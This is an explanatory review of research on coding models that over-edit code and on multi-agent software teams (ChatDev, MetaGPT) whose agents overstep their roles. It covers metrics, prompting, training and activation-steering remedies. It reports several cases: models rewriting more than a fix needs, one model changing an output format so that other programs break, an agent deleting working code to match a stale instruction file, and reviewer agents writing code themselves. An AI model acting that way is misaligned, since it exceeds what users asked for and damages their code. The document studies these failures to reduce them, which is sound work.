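To compare repairs across functions, Zhu and colleagues use the Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of tokens one must insert, delete or replace to turn one program into another. They divide it by the number of tokens in the longer program to get a normalised distance, d. If C is the buggy code, G the smallest repair and M the model's repair, the excess edit distance is:

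E = d(M, C) − d(G, C)

Suppose a 50-token function needs one changed token, so d(G, C) is 1/50, or 0.02. The model returns an 80-token function that is 40 edits away from the buggy one, so d(M, C) is 40/80, or 0.50. The excess is the difference, 0.48. An excess of zero means the model changed no more than necessary. The calculation ignores comments and formatting and covers only repairs that pass the tests, since a model could otherwise score well by changing nothing.

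A short patch can still be hard to follow, so Zhu and colleagues also measured cognitive complexity, a score that rises with branches and nesting. To check the measures against human judgment, they asked three experienced developers to compare 100 pairs of working repairs without knowing which models wrote them. Where a majority of the developers preferred one repair, excess distance matched their choice of the easier one to review in 94.8 percent of pairs and their choice of the one more faithful to the original in 96.9 percent. Added complexity matched their choices only about 70 percent of the time.

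A large excess doesn't always mean over-editing. In an audit of 100 repairs with a large excess, an annotator found needless edits in 79, judged 17 to be valid alternative fixes, and couldn't decide about the other 4.

### One added clause

Each model received every task with each of two requests. The ordinary request ended with "What is wrong? Fix and complete my function." The other added "but keep as much of the original code as possible" to the last sentence. The researchers tested 50 settings, counting a model with and without extended reasoning as two. On average, the added clause lowered the excess from 0.195 to 0.131, or from about 20 needless token changes to 13 in a 100-token function that stays the same length. It also reduced added complexity by 26.6 percent and raised the share of repairs that passed the tests by 2.3 percentage points.

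The table shows six of the models, all with reasoning.

| Model | Excess, ordinary request | Excess with clause | Tests passed, ordinary request | Tests passed with clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.075 | 0.059 | 91.2% | 93.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.145 | 0.077 | 85.8% | 87.7% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.265 | 0.218 | 76.3% | 77.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.299 | 0.159 | 82.3% | 83.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.395 | 0.226 | 72.3% | 81.0% |
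| GPT-5 | 0.438 | 0.228 | 71.3% | 78.5% |

The choice of model could matter more than the clause. GPT-5.5 with the clause had twice the excess of Claude Opus 4.7 without it. The clause raised the pass rate in 40 of the 50 settings, probably because a rewrite gives a model more chances to break working code. But DeepSeek R1's pass rate fell from 82.0 to 78.2 percent.

The wording of the ordinary request may have inflated the excess. "Complete my function" suggests that something is missing, and a model might add input checks in response. But both requests contain the word "complete", so it can't explain the difference between them.

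In *Precise Debugging Benchmark*, Chai and colleagues (2026) also planted bugs and found a similar effect using a different measure, precision, which is roughly the share of a model's changed lines that the repair needed. Gemini 2.5 Pro's precision was 40 points lower when they let it debug freely than when they asked for minimal edits. Even with that instruction, precision on single-line bugs was only 71.8 percent for the best model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and 39.7 percent for GPT-5.1-Codex. On a harder set with longer bugs, Claude Opus 4.7 reached 77.8 percent and GPT-5.5 reached 60.9 percent. Letting models see test results and try again helped them pass more tests but didn't make their edits more precise.

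Firmer wording reduced the excess further in a small experiment by Zhu and colleagues on Qwen3-14B. The excess was 0.123 with the ordinary request and 0.074 with the clause. It fell to 0.035 when they asked for the smallest possible patch and to 0.024 when they set a limit of three changed lines. Pass rates stayed between 79 and 81 percent. The three-line limit suited this benchmark, where no repair needs more than two lines, but on a larger bug it could prevent a proper fix.

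Reasoning had mixed effects. With the ordinary request, it slightly reduced the excess for most of the models compared, but it made GPT-5.5's repairs considerably more complex. With the clause, Grok 4.3 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 made smaller edits when they reasoned, while DeepSeek V3.2 made larger ones. Bigger models didn't reliably rewrite less either. In the Qwen2.5-Coder family, pass rates generally increased with size, but the excess rose from 0.108 at 14 billion parameters to 0.127 at 32 billion.

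### What the extra code does

Zhu and colleagues examined 530 working repairs written by five frontier models to see what models add. Each repair had an excess of at least 0.5. GPT-5.5 sorted the repairs into five categories, and a repair could belong to more than one.

| Category | Share | Needed repair | What the model did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defensive generalisation | 64.2% | Accept numbers stored as text | Added JSON parsing, extra input checks and new plot labels |
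| Data-flow rewrite | 63.2% | Correct a check for empty input | Rebuilt the counting of fruit with new dictionaries and loops |
| Contract drift | 34.7% | Correct the timing and a line index in a program that logs processor use | Wrote one JSON array instead of one record per line |
| Feature accretion | 23.6% | Correct two numbers in a plotting function | Drew a new figure with extra curves, a legend and a grid |
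| Dependency fallback | 3.2% | Correct a word count | Added a built-in list of words to ignore |

GPT-5.5 wrote about two-fifths of these repairs itself. Without them, the share of repairs with defensive generalisation falls to 53.0 percent, and data-flow rewrites become the most common category.

Contract drift is potentially the most damaging. The new processor log passed the tests, but any other program that reads it one record at a time would stop working. Defensive checks can cause errors too. *From Empirical Evaluation to Context-Aware Enhancement* (2025) describes a model repairing code that reads messages from tracking devices. The correct fix was one check that enough data remained before reading a status code. The model added six checks, one of which could skip the time field without moving past its data. The program would then read part of the time as the status and record a wrong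 position. The tests passed because none covered such a message.

Models over-edit even when they can usually fix the bug. They fixed 87.4 percent of bugs in which a slice (a section of a list) began or ended one place off, the highest pass rate among the bug types most associated with over-editing. Yet these repairs had the largest average excess, 0.353. Zhu and colleagues suggest that models can treat a small mistake like this as a sign that the surrounding code is unsafe, and so rework that code too.

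### Editing code that another model wrote

The clause worked well on planted bugs, but a study published the same month found little benefit from a much longer instruction. In *CROCODIL*, Zhong, Thimmaiah and colleagues (2026) tested whether models change code more when another model wrote it. Five models wrote their own versions of functions from Rust projects. Each model then edited all the versions to make a change that a developer had made in the real project.

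Zhong and colleagues scored each edit from 0, the smallest any of the five models made on that task, to 1, the largest. The four open-weight models made smaller edits to their own code than to other models' code in 14 of 16 comparisons, though only 7 of the differences were statistically significant. Qwen3.5, for example, averaged 0.24 on its own code and between 0.27 and 0.38 on the others'. Claude Haiku 4.5 did not show this pattern. The comparisons cover different sets of tasks, since Qwen3.5 had 603 usable functions and Olmo3 7B only 79, which may explain some of the difference.

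They then tried to reduce the size of Olmo3 7B's edits, which were the largest. Their strict prompt gave the model ten guidelines, including to leave control flow, variable names, error messages and comments unchanged, and to check before submitting that every changed line was necessary. They also trained a version of the model to make smaller edits. The table gives the average size of the edits, scored this time against a pool that included all three versions of Olmo3.

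| Author of the code | Olmo3 7B | With strict prompt | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 35B | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.20 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.22 |
| Olmo3 7B | 0.47 | 0.51 | 0.21 |
| Olmo3.1 32B | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.24 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.45 | 0.52 | 0.15 |

The strict prompt barely reduced the edits to three models' code and increased them for the other two. With it, the share of edits that passed all tests fell from 16.9 to 12.3 percent on Qwen3.5's code but rose from 12.4 to 19.3 percent on Claude Haiku 4.5's. Zhong and colleagues conclude that prompting can't replace training here, but they tried only one strict prompt on one weak model.

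That weakness could explain part of the disagreement with Zhu and colleagues. In *QiMeng-PRepair*, Ke, Zhang and colleagues (2026) added one sentence asking for minimal changes and measured the share of repairs that were both correct and no larger than the reference fix. On Python bugs, this share rose from 44.9 to 63.8 percent for Gemini 2.0 Flash and from 60.7 to 66.5 percent for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, but fell from 33.7 to 32.1 percent for the 3-billion-parameter version. However, Zhu and colleagues found that their clause reduced the excess throughout the Qwen2.5-Coder family, whose smallest model has half a billion parameters, so a small model can respond to such a request.

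The difference in tasks probably matters more. When a ten-line function has one wrong token, keeping as much code as possible is always good advice. A change to a real project may involve new behaviour, and telling a model to change only what is necessary helps only if it can work out what that is. Olmo3 often couldn't, since at least three-quarters of its edits failed some test even without the strict prompt. Olmo3 also had to apply ten guidelines from the system prompt, whereas Zhu and colleagues put a single clause at the end of the request.

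The two studies also measured edits differently. Zhu and colleagues counted only working repairs and subtracted the smallest repair from each, while the table above includes failed edits and the changes that the task required. But the disagreement remains when we count only the tasks that Olmo3 solved both with and without the strict prompt, because the strict prompt still led to larger edits on four of the five models' code. Separating the explanations would require testing the short clause on Olmo3 and the ten guidelines on a stronger model.

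### Training models to make smaller edits

Training can also cause over-editing. Ke and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Coder-7B with reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers and training favours those that earn a higher reward. They rewarded the model only for correct repairs. Its pass rate on Python bugs rose from 86.3 to 89.8 percent, but the share of repairs that were both correct and no larger than the reference fix fell from 60.7 to 47.4 percent. On Verilog, a hardware design language, the pass rate rose from 57.4 to 68.4 percent, while this share fell from 36.7 to 8.5 percent.

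Ke and colleagues then added a penalty for large edits, which applied only when enough of the model's attempts at a problem succeeded. With this reward, 68.7 percent of the Verilog repairs passed the tests, and 68.1 percent both passed and were small. The model therefore did not need large rewrites to pass more tests.

Zhu and colleagues compared several training methods on Qwen3-4B, using planted bugs. In supervised training, the model learned from examples of the smallest repair. In a second version, it learned from its own smallest working repairs. Preference training taught it to favour its smallest working repair over its largest. Reinforcement learning used the following reward for a working repair with excess E:

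r = 0.1 − E

A failed repair scored −0.2, so a working repair with an excess above 0.3 scored lower than a failed one. The table shows results on kinds of bugs that weren't in the training data, and scores on LiveCodeBench, a general programming test. The original model scored 32.6 percent on LiveCodeBench.

| Training method | Tests passed | Excess | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised, smallest repairs | 45.8% | −0.008 | 17.7% |
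| Supervised, own smallest working repairs | 78.0% | 0.107 | 25.7% |
| Preference training | 78.7% | 0.092 | 28.0% |
| Reinforcement learning | 78.2% | 0.050 | 33.2% |

A model given supervised training on the smallest repairs passed the tests 93.2 percent of the time on familiar kinds of bugs but failed more than half the time on new kinds. It had apparently learned to reverse particular changes rather than to edit sparingly. Reinforcement learning generalized much better, even to real Java bugs. On those, it reduced a 14-billion-parameter model's excess editing from 0.105 to 0.074 with almost no change in its pass rate, although the model fixed only about 15 percent of the bugs.

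The training in *CROCODIL* also used reinforcement learning. Its reward multiplied a score for working code by one for small edits, so a model needed both for a high reward. After training on 355 tasks, Olmo3 7B passed all the tests more often on every model's code except its own. But it sometimes changed too little, returning the code unchanged in 19.9 percent of cases and often failing to change a name throughout a function in renaming tasks.

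*How Do Developers Edit AI-Generated Code* (Liang, Bairathi and colleagues, 2026) found a similar trade-off in a study of 53,600 edits by more than 1,000 developers. The researchers asked models to predict the final version of AI-written code after seeing the code and a developer's first change to it. On 15 problems the researchers wrote to measure over-editing, frontier models changed an average of 3.5 lines that should have stayed the same, even though the researchers had instructed them to "make the minimal necessary edits." Smaller models fine-tuned on the developers' edits changed an average of 1.5 such lines.

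In one problem, the developer had begun to add a comment, and DeepSeek V3.2 removed it and rewrote the loop below. Undoing the developer's change accounted for 71 percent of the frontier models' errors. The fine-tuned models were more restrained but less often right. The best of them scored 0.53 out of 1 for correctness, compared with 0.71 for the best frontier model. In 26 percent of the errors after fine-tuning, the model left the code as the developer had changed it. The 3.5 and 1.5 lines come from different models, so the difference between them doesn't isolate the effect of fine-tuning.

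### When a larger change is wanted

Zhu and colleagues limit their claims to local repairs. A user may want a broad rewrite when asking for a new feature or a reorganisation, or when a bug is a symptom of bad design. The standing instructions can also call for one. *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (2026) tested agents on projects whose instruction files no longer matched the code. In 20 of 80 runs, OpenAI's Codex CLI rewrote working code to match the file, removing a median of 198 lines, and the original tests then failed in 17 of those runs. Codex CLI did no such rewriting when one added sentence made the agents favour the existing code. Claude Code never did it, with or without the sentence.

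Even for bug fixes, a large patch may contain changes people want. In *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?*, Goel, Steenhoek and Hu (2026) studied 7,660 successful patches by 18 models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Sonnet 5. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks from real Python projects, the median model changed 2.33 times as many lines as the developers had. But 61 percent of the extra edits were tests and 13 percent were documentation. The tests caught 68 percent of the small bugs that the researchers planted in the patched code.

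Goel and colleagues looked for unnecessary code by removing each block of a patch in turn and rerunning the task's tests. By this standard, about 11 percent of the agents' code blocks were unnecessary, slightly less than the share in the developers' own patches. When they also counted a block as necessary if removing it changed the program's behaviour in the same way as the developer's patch, the developers had the smaller share of unnecessary blocks. On DeepSWE, a second set of longer tasks, most of the extra edits were code, and the models that solved more tasks also left more unnecessary code.

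Most of the unnecessary blocks changed the program's behavior, so reviewers can't safely ignore them. When Goel and colleagues asked the models to justify each part of a finished patch and drop the rest, the models removed only 35.5 percent of the unnecessary code. Automatic pruning, which deleted any block that wasn't needed to pass the available tests, removed 67.3 percent, but about one in ten of the pruned patches no longer solved the task.

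Luo, Keung and colleagues (2026), in *Refine After Generation*, also found that asking for minimal changes hardly reduced the size of patches on SWE-bench Verified. A small second model trained to shorten finished patches worked better. Across four repair systems, it cut the average patch from 242 percent more changes than the developer's to 4 percent more, without reducing the number of issues solved. Other methods, including prompting, reduced the number of solved issues by 49 to 217.

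## Reviewers and managers that write the code themselves

When ChatDev's Code Reviewer writes a new version of the program, it is doing another agent's job, unlike a bug fixer that rewrites a whole function and so does too much of its own. The chief executive and product officer agents in ChatDev's simulated company leave their roles nearly twice as often as the Code Reviewer does.

### Two simulated software companies

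*ChatDev* (Qian, Liu and colleagues, 2023) describes a system that turns a short request into a program, such as Gomoku, a board game won by placing five stones in a row. The agents work through design, coding and testing phases, each divided into subtasks. Two agents discuss each subtask, one giving instructions and the other responding, until they agree. Later phases receive only the agreed result, so the agents don't have to read every earlier conversation.

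In the Gomoku example, the officers choose a desktop application written in Python, and the Programmer writes it. The Reviewer is then asked for its most important comment and instructions for fixing the problem. It notices that two functions are still empty, one for finding the winner and one for checking whether the board is full. It explains in words what each must do, and the Programmer writes the code. Unfinished functions were the subject of 34.85 percent of the review discussions, so a Reviewer often has the chance to write the missing code itself.

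Qian and colleagues expected role flipping and tried to prevent it with paired system prompts in the style of CAMEL. But they deliberately allowed one reversal, in which the assistant may question the instructor before answering, for example about the exact name of a missing library. This isn't overstepping, because the assistant still leaves the decision to its partner.

In *MetaGPT* (Hong, Zhuge and colleagues, 2023), the agents in a simulated software company communicate mostly through documents instead of conversation. The Product Manager writes a requirements document, the Architect turns it into a list of files and interfaces, and the Project Manager divides the work into tasks. The Engineer then writes the code, and the QA Engineer tests it. Agents post their documents to a shared pool, read only the kinds relevant to their role, and start work once the documents they need are available.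 According to *Improving the Efficiency of Language Agent Teams with Adaptive Task Graphs* (2026), each agent works from the previous agent's output instead of the shared project, so files can end up where the Architect planned them and not where the task needs them.

Hong and colleagues tested whether the extra roles were worth having by adding them to the Engineer step by step. Working alone, the Engineer produced programs that scored 1 out of 4 for running properly and needed 10 manual corrections. With the Product Manager, Architect and Project Manager added, the score rose to 4 and corrections fell to 2.5, while the cost rose from $0.92 to $1.39. These are averages over only two tasks. Each new role also added a planning document, so a single agent that wrote the same documents might have done as well.

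The two papers rank MetaGPT and ChatDev in opposite order. Hong and colleagues scored MetaGPT's programs 3.75 out of 4 and ChatDev's 2.25, but Qian and colleagues found that 88 percent of ChatDev's programs ran, compared with 41 percent of MetaGPT's.

### Which agents overstep

Yang and colleagues ran both systems with Qwen2.5-7B on 2,000 programming tasks from SWE-Dev, a dataset based on real software projects. The table gives the overstepping rate for each role.

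| ChatDev role | Rate | MetaGPT role | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chief Executive Officer | 35.7% | Product Manager | 19.2% |
| Chief Product Officer | 31.9% | Project Manager | 15.7% |
| Code Reviewer | 18.5% | QA Engineer | 2.1% |
| Programmer | 1.4% | Architect | 0.9% |
| Chief Technology Officer | 1.2% | Engineer | 0.6% |
| Software Test Engineer | 0.7% | | |

Most agents that overstep their roles are assigned to discuss or plan a program without building it, and the agents assigned to write the code hardly ever overstep. Zhou and colleagues observed that overstepping in ChatDev occurs mainly while the chief executive and the product officer discuss requirements. The managers were not necessarily all writing code, because either officer can overstep by making a decision that belongs to the other.

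The role descriptions may be partly to blame. The version that Qian and colleagues published describes the chief executive as a decision-maker, leader, manager and "executor", which leaves little outside the job. According to its description, the Reviewer can "fix bugs to increase code quality and robustness", although the review task calls only for a comment and instructions. Yang and colleagues kept ChatDev's original role instructions. If their copy included that line, a Reviewer that supplied corrected code was following its description even though it disobeyed its task, and some of the 18.5 percent would be due to a badly written role. Vague wording can't be the whole explanation, because the technology officer's description is just as vague and that agent almost never overstepped its role.

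### A score for role clarity

An LLM judge can label an overstep, but its label is hard to use directly in training. Zhou and colleagues therefore devised a measure that can be computed from the text alone and changes smoothly as the model changes.

They begin by running each role description, and everything each agent wrote, through a language model. Averaging the numbers in the model's last layer gives one vector per text. They then compare the vector for agent i's behaviour, bᵢ, with the vector for each role description, rⱼ, using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction:

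sᵢⱼ = cos(bᵢ, rⱼ)

Each row of the resulting table compares one agent with all the roles. A softmax converts the row into positive shares that add up to 1:

pᵢⱼ = exp(sᵢⱼ / τ) / Σₖ exp(sᵢₖ / τ)

The temperature, τ, controls how strongly the shares favour the best match, and a low temperature exaggerates small differences. If every agent matched its own role and no other, the matrix P would have ones on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, which makes it the identity matrix, I. The role clarity matrix is the departure from this ideal:

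M = P − I

The Frobenius norm, ‖M‖, measures the size of the departure. It is the square root of the sum of all the squared entries. The role clarity score is then:

C = 1 / (1 + ‖M‖)

Take a company with only a Programmer and a Reviewer, and a temperature of 0.1. The Programmer's text has a similarity of 0.8 to its own description and 0.5 to the Reviewer's. The Reviewer's text has a similarity of 0.7 to the Programmer's description and only 0.6 to its own. The softmax gives:

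| Behaviour | Share for the Programmer's role | Share for the Reviewer's role |
|---|---|---|
| Programmer | 0.953 | 0.047 |
| Reviewer | 0.731 | 0.269 |

The diagonal entries are 0.953 and 0.269. Subtracting the identity matrix leaves −0.047 and 0.047 in the top row, and 0.731 and −0.731 in the bottom row. The norm is therefore:

‖M‖ = √(0.047² + 0.047² + 0.731² + 0.731²) = 1.036

The score is 1 / 2.036, or 0.491. Almost all of the departure comes from the Reviewer.

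With two roles, a perfect match scores 1 and a complete swap scores one third. If both agents' texts fit both descriptions equally well, the score is 0.5. A team with one faithful agent and one that writes like its colleague therefore gets about the same score as a team whose texts don't distinguish the roles. Raising the temperature from 0.1 to 1 changes the score for the same four similarities to 0.511.

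### Wording and conduct

The score compares texts, so it can only detect overstepping that changes how an agent's text reads. A Reviewer that explains how to fill an empty function will use many of the same words as one that fills it. A product officer could also take over the chief executive's decisions while writing only about product design.

The training experiments by Zhou and colleagues show that wording and conduct can come apart. They ran ChatDev on SWE-Dev tasks and kept only the conversations in which both officers followed their roles and the required format. They then trained the chief executive and the product officer on these examples with LoRA, a method that leaves a model's original weights alone and trains a small set of additional ones. In the full version, the training also penalised low role clarity. The quantity to minimise was:

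L = L(text) − (λ / n) Σᵢ log pᵢᵢ

L(text) is the usual penalty for predicting the example text badly, n is the number of agents, and λ sets the weight of the clarity term. In the two-agent company above, the Programmer would add 0.049 to the sum and the Reviewer would add 1.313, so training would mostly adjust the Reviewer.

The table compares the full version with training on the examples alone.

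| Training | Qwen2.5-7B, tasks with an overstep | Qwen2.5-7B, clarity score | Llama-3.1-8B, tasks with an overstep | Llama-3.1-8B, clarity score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.4% | 0.533 | 43.4% | 0.501 |
| Examples only | 10.6% | 0.521 | 0.0% | 0.530 |
| Examples and clarity term | 8.4% | 0.908 | 0.2% | 0.853 |

The examples alone eliminated most of the overstepping but barely changed the clarity score, which fell slightly for Qwen. Adding the clarity term then raised the score greatly, but it reduced overstepping by only another 2.2 points with Qwen and not at all with Llama. Someone who looked only at the clarity scores would conclude that the examples had done nothing.

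The score may rise without any change in what the agents write. Training adjusts the network that turns behaviour into vectors, while the vectors for the role descriptions come from the original, fixed network. Training can therefore move the behaviour vectors closer to the role vectors without changing the behaviour.

The overstepping rate also has a weakness, because an agent can break the protocol for ending a discussion without doing another agent's job. ChatDev's officers are supposed to end a discussion by sending a fixed marker followed by their decision, and Zhou and colleagues treat a properly closed conversation as one without overstepping. They also report rates that include badly formatted markers, which raises Qwen's rate from 46.4 to 67.0 percent before training and from 8.4 to 9.0 percent after. The untrained model's rate therefore depends heavily on whether formatting errors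 count. In a sample brainstorming session from Qian and colleagues, the officers agree without ever sending the marker, and ChatDev has to extract their conclusion from the transcript.

Training one officer at a time also gave odd results. With Llama, training only the chief executive reduced the rate from 43.4 to 0.65 percent, even though the product officer was unchanged. With Qwen, training only the chief executive hardly helped (40.6 percent), but training only the product officer lowered the rate to 18.0 percent. Perhaps one officer's better replies kept the other in its role, or the rate may mostly reflect how a single agent handles the end of the discussion.

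### Better behaviour, slightly better programs

The abstract by Zhou and colleagues reports that overstepping with Qwen fell from 46.4 to 8.4 percent and that the "task success rate" rose from 0.677 to 0.691. But the overstepping rates are for SWE-Dev, while the success rates are for the Software Requirement Description Dataset (SRDD), a set of 1,200 requests for programs that Qian and colleagues compiled. On SRDD, overstepping fell even more, from 81.3 to 15.5 percent, alongside the same small gain in task success.

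The success rate is the average of three scores, which the paper elsewhere calls quality. Completeness is the share of programs without unfinished placeholders, executability is the share that compile and are ready to run, and consistency is the similarity between vectors for the request and the code. None of these measures whether the program does what the user wanted, so a Gomoku game that declares the wrong winner could score well on all three.

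After training, Qwen's programs had fewer placeholders and matched the requests a little better, but the share that ran fell from 97.1 to 95.6 percent. Llama gained more, improving on all three scores. Its overstepping rate on SRDD dropped from 62.3 percent to zero, and its quality rose from 0.617 to 0.676.

### Steering an agent while it writes

Yang and colleagues intervene while the model generates its reply, without retraining it. For each token, every layer of a language model produces a list of numbers, called activations, that the next layer takes as input. Adding a role instruction to a prompt shifted these activations in a consistent direction. Activations also differed visibly between replies that overstepped the role and replies that didn't. Their method, Dynamic Role Activation Steering (DRAS), uses the shift to steer an agent back towards its role and the difference to decide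 how strongly to steer.

The preparation starts with a role vector. For each of N task contexts, Yang and colleagues run the model with and without the role instruction and record the activations for the last token at one layer. The role vector is the average difference:

v = (1/N) Σₙ (hₙ(with role) − hₙ(without role))

Averaging over many contexts removes most of what is peculiar to each task and leaves the effect of the instruction.

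They then train a detector on the activations from past replies, half of which overstepped. The detector is very simple. It multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds the results and a constant, and converts the total into a probability between 0 and 1:

p = σ(w · h + b)

During generation, the detector estimates this probability for each new token, and the system corrects the activations before the next layer receives them:

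h′ = h + α p v

Here α is a fixed base strength, 1.2 for Qwen. If the detector estimates a 5 percent probability of overstepping, the system adds 0.06 times the role vector. At 90 percent, it adds 1.08 times the vector, which is more than the full effect of the original role instruction.

In the example of the unfinished program about world cultures, the detector's estimate began to rise before the unsteered Reviewer had written anything outside its role. With steering, the Reviewer made the same criticism but supplied no code. It wrote that "the Programmer should add a cultural-fact data source", along with fact selection and user interaction.

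The correction worked best in the middle-to-late layers, and too large a base strength made the results worse. DRAS also requires access to the model's activations. A company that runs an open-weight model has that access, but a customer who uses a model only through a provider's interface usually doesn't.

### Five ways of keeping agents in their roles

Yang and colleagues compared DRAS with the original prompts and three other remedies on the 1,200 SRDD requests. They applied each remedy only to the roles that overstepped often, which in ChatDev were the chief executive, the product officer and the Reviewer.

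The easiest remedy is to add a short instruction to the role prompt telling the agent to follow its responsibilities and avoid overstepping. The instruction includes two example replies from other tasks, one that stayed within the role and one that didn't. In the judge-and-retry method, GPT-4o checks each reply. If it finds an overstep, the agent sees its old reply with a summary of the violation and must write a new one. The fine-tuning follows Zhou and colleagues' approach and uses 800 trajectories per role in which the agent behaved well.

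These are the results for ChatDev with Qwen2.5-7B. Time and tokens are per task.

| Method | Tasks with an overstep | Overstepping trajectories | Quality | Time (seconds) | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original prompt | 42.67% | 987 | 0.755 | 341 | 37,700 |
| Boundary instruction with two examples | 25.92% | 389 | 0.813 | 294 | 31,900 |
| Judge and retry | 15.25% | 257 | 0.811 | 461 | 51,300 |
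| Fine-tuning | 11.50% | 196 | 0.830 | 228 | 26,100 |
| DRAS | 7.75% | 132 | 0.838 | 211 | 24,300 |

The boundary instruction cut the number of overstepping trajectories by three-fifths and needed no training. Although it made the prompts longer, the tasks took less time and used fewer tokens overall. The instruction and the two examples always appeared together, so the experiment doesn't show which of them caused these improvements.

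Judge and retry was the slowest method, because it has to generate the faulty reply, check it and generate a replacement. An overstep remained in 15.25 percent of the tasks, even though GPT-4o applied the same criteria within the method and in the final evaluation, which should have given the method an advantage. Either Qwen often repeated the mistake after receiving a description of it, or the judge was less consistent than its agreement with human labels suggests.

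All four remedies try to change what an agent writes. None takes away its ability to write code, as a restriction on permissions would.

On MetaGPT with Llama-3.1-8B, DRAS again did best, but the order of the others changed.

| Method | Tasks with an overstep | Overstepping trajectories | Quality | Time (seconds) | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original prompt | 25.33% | 423 | 0.685 | 499 | 47,800 |
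| Boundary instruction with two examples | 18.75% | 261 | 0.724 | 453 | 42,400 |
| Judge and retry | 15.33% | 203 | 0.745 | 531 | 54,200 |
| Fine-tuning | 19.33% | 247 | 0.722 | 361 | 37,900 |
| DRAS | 7.83% | 114 | 0.761 | 319 | 29,300 |

In MetaGPT, the boundary instruction did about as well as fine-tuning on both overstepping and quality, with a tiny fraction of the effort. Fine-tuning saved time and tokens, but for Qwen it took 45.3 gigabytes of memory per role, compared with 16.4 for DRAS, and about 8.7 times as much computation. A developer who can't change the model's weights or activations therefore loses less by relying on a prompt in MetaGPT than the ChatDev results suggest.

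Yang and colleagues also measured quality for the two remaining combinations, ChatDev with Llama and MetaGPT with Qwen. DRAS had the highest average in both, though with MetaGPT and Qwen it beat fine-tuning by only 0.734 to 0.727.

### Why constant steering lowered quality

The detector makes mistakes, and when it misses an overstep, DRAS hardly intervenes. Removing the detector and adding the role vector at full strength to every token would avoid this. In ChatDev with Qwen, this constant steering reduced overstepping further, from 7.75 to 5.92 percent of tasks, but quality fell from 0.838 to 0.821. In MetaGPT with Llama, overstepping fell from 7.83 to 6.75 percent and quality from 0.761 to 0.742.

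Constant steering can do harm because most replies don't need correcting. When a Reviewer is already in its role and writing a sensible comment, a strong push moves its activations away from the values that were producing good text. Yang and colleagues saw constant steering occasionally turn such replies into meaningless or abnormal output. This output doesn't overstep, so it lowers the overstepping rate even though it makes the program worse.

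A switch that turned steering fully on above a probability of 0.5 and off below it was no better. In ChatDev, agents still overstepped their roles in 9.83 percent of tasks with the switch, and quality was 0.822. A switch gives an agent drifting out of its role no correction at 0.49 and the full correction at 0.51. Scaling the correction to the probability gives an uncertain estimate only a moderate effect, whether it is right or wrong.

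### Does overstepping make the programs worse?

In ChatDev with Qwen2.5-7B and the original prompts, tasks with an overstep scored 20.75 percent lower on quality than tasks without one and took 86.24 percent longer. This is a correlation, though Yang and colleagues present it as the impact of overstepping. A vague or difficult request could cause both the officers' overstepping and the poor program. The extra time is even harder to interpret, because writing unwanted code takes time, but a long conversation also gives the agents more chances to overstep.

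The remedies provide better evidence because they change the amount of overstepping on the same set of requests. If overstepping caused the entire difference in quality, we can work out how much each remedy should have helped. Let a be the average quality of tasks without an overstep. The original prompts gave an average of 0.755 with oversteps in 42.67 percent of tasks, so, assuming the 20.75 percent gap holds for these requests:

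0.755 = a × (0.5733 + 0.4267 × 0.7925)

This gives *a* ≈ 0.829. Putting each remedy's overstepping rate into the same formula gives the quality expected if the remedy only prevented oversteps.

| Method | Expected quality | Measured quality |
|---|---|---|
| Boundary instruction with two examples | 0.784 | 0.813 |
| Judge and retry | 0.802 | 0.811 |
| Fine-tuning | 0.809 | 0.830 |
| DRAS | 0.815 | 0.838 |

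Every remedy did better than this, even though the calculation attributes the whole gap to overstepping. DRAS exceeded 0.829, the estimated average for tasks that originally had no oversteps. The remedies must therefore have improved the agents' work in other ways. That is easy to believe of the boundary instruction, which includes an example of a good reply, and of fine-tuning, which trains the agent on 800 of them.

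Judge and retry comes closest to the expected value and is the most selective remedy, since it replaces a reply only when the judge finds an overstep. Its gain is the best evidence here that replies with oversteps do damage. But the agent also gets a second attempt and some feedback, which might improve any reply. Separating the two effects would require regenerating an equal number of replies that stayed within their roles.

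Another comparison suggests that how often agents overstep matters less than one would expect from the headline figures. In ChatDev with Qwen, the share of tasks with an overstep was almost 11 percentage points lower with judge and retry than with the boundary instruction, but program quality was nearly the same (0.811 and 0.813).

The two studies also report different gains from training. Both fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B, ran ChatDev and tested it on SRDD. Zhou and colleagues reduced the overstepping rate by 66 percentage points and saw quality rise by 0.014, while Yang and colleagues reduced it by 31 points and saw quality rise by 0.075. Before training, the system overstepped in 81.3 percent of tasks in Zhou and colleagues' study and 42.67 percent in Yang and colleagues', with consistency scores of 0.359 and 0.693. Part of the discrepancy probably arises because one study counted oversteps by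 closing markers and the other by GPT-4o's verdicts. Yang and colleagues also trained the Reviewer in addition to the two officers. The quality gain in either paper is therefore a poor guide to what the same training would achieve in another installation of ChatDev.

### Small models from 2024

Both teams tested their remedies only on Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, which were small even when they were released in 2024. Yang and colleagues also measured overstepping in ChatDev at different model sizes. They report rates of 35.8 percent for the 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 and 55.9 percent for a "2.5B" version. Qwen2.5 has no model of that size, and the nearest have 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, so the label is probably a misprint, perhaps from confusion with the 2.5 in the model's name.

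The rate falls slowly as model size increases. Doubling the size from 7 to 14 billion parameters lowers it by only about seven points. Extending this trend to today's largest models would be guesswork, because they differ in training as well as size, and larger models did not reliably do better at leaving code alone or at ignoring stray notes in a text. Yang and colleagues justify their choice of models by arguing that phones and similar devices can run only small or medium-sized ones, so a team of agents on such a device would have to use models like these.

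## Verifiers that edit: a rule in the prompt against a lock on the files

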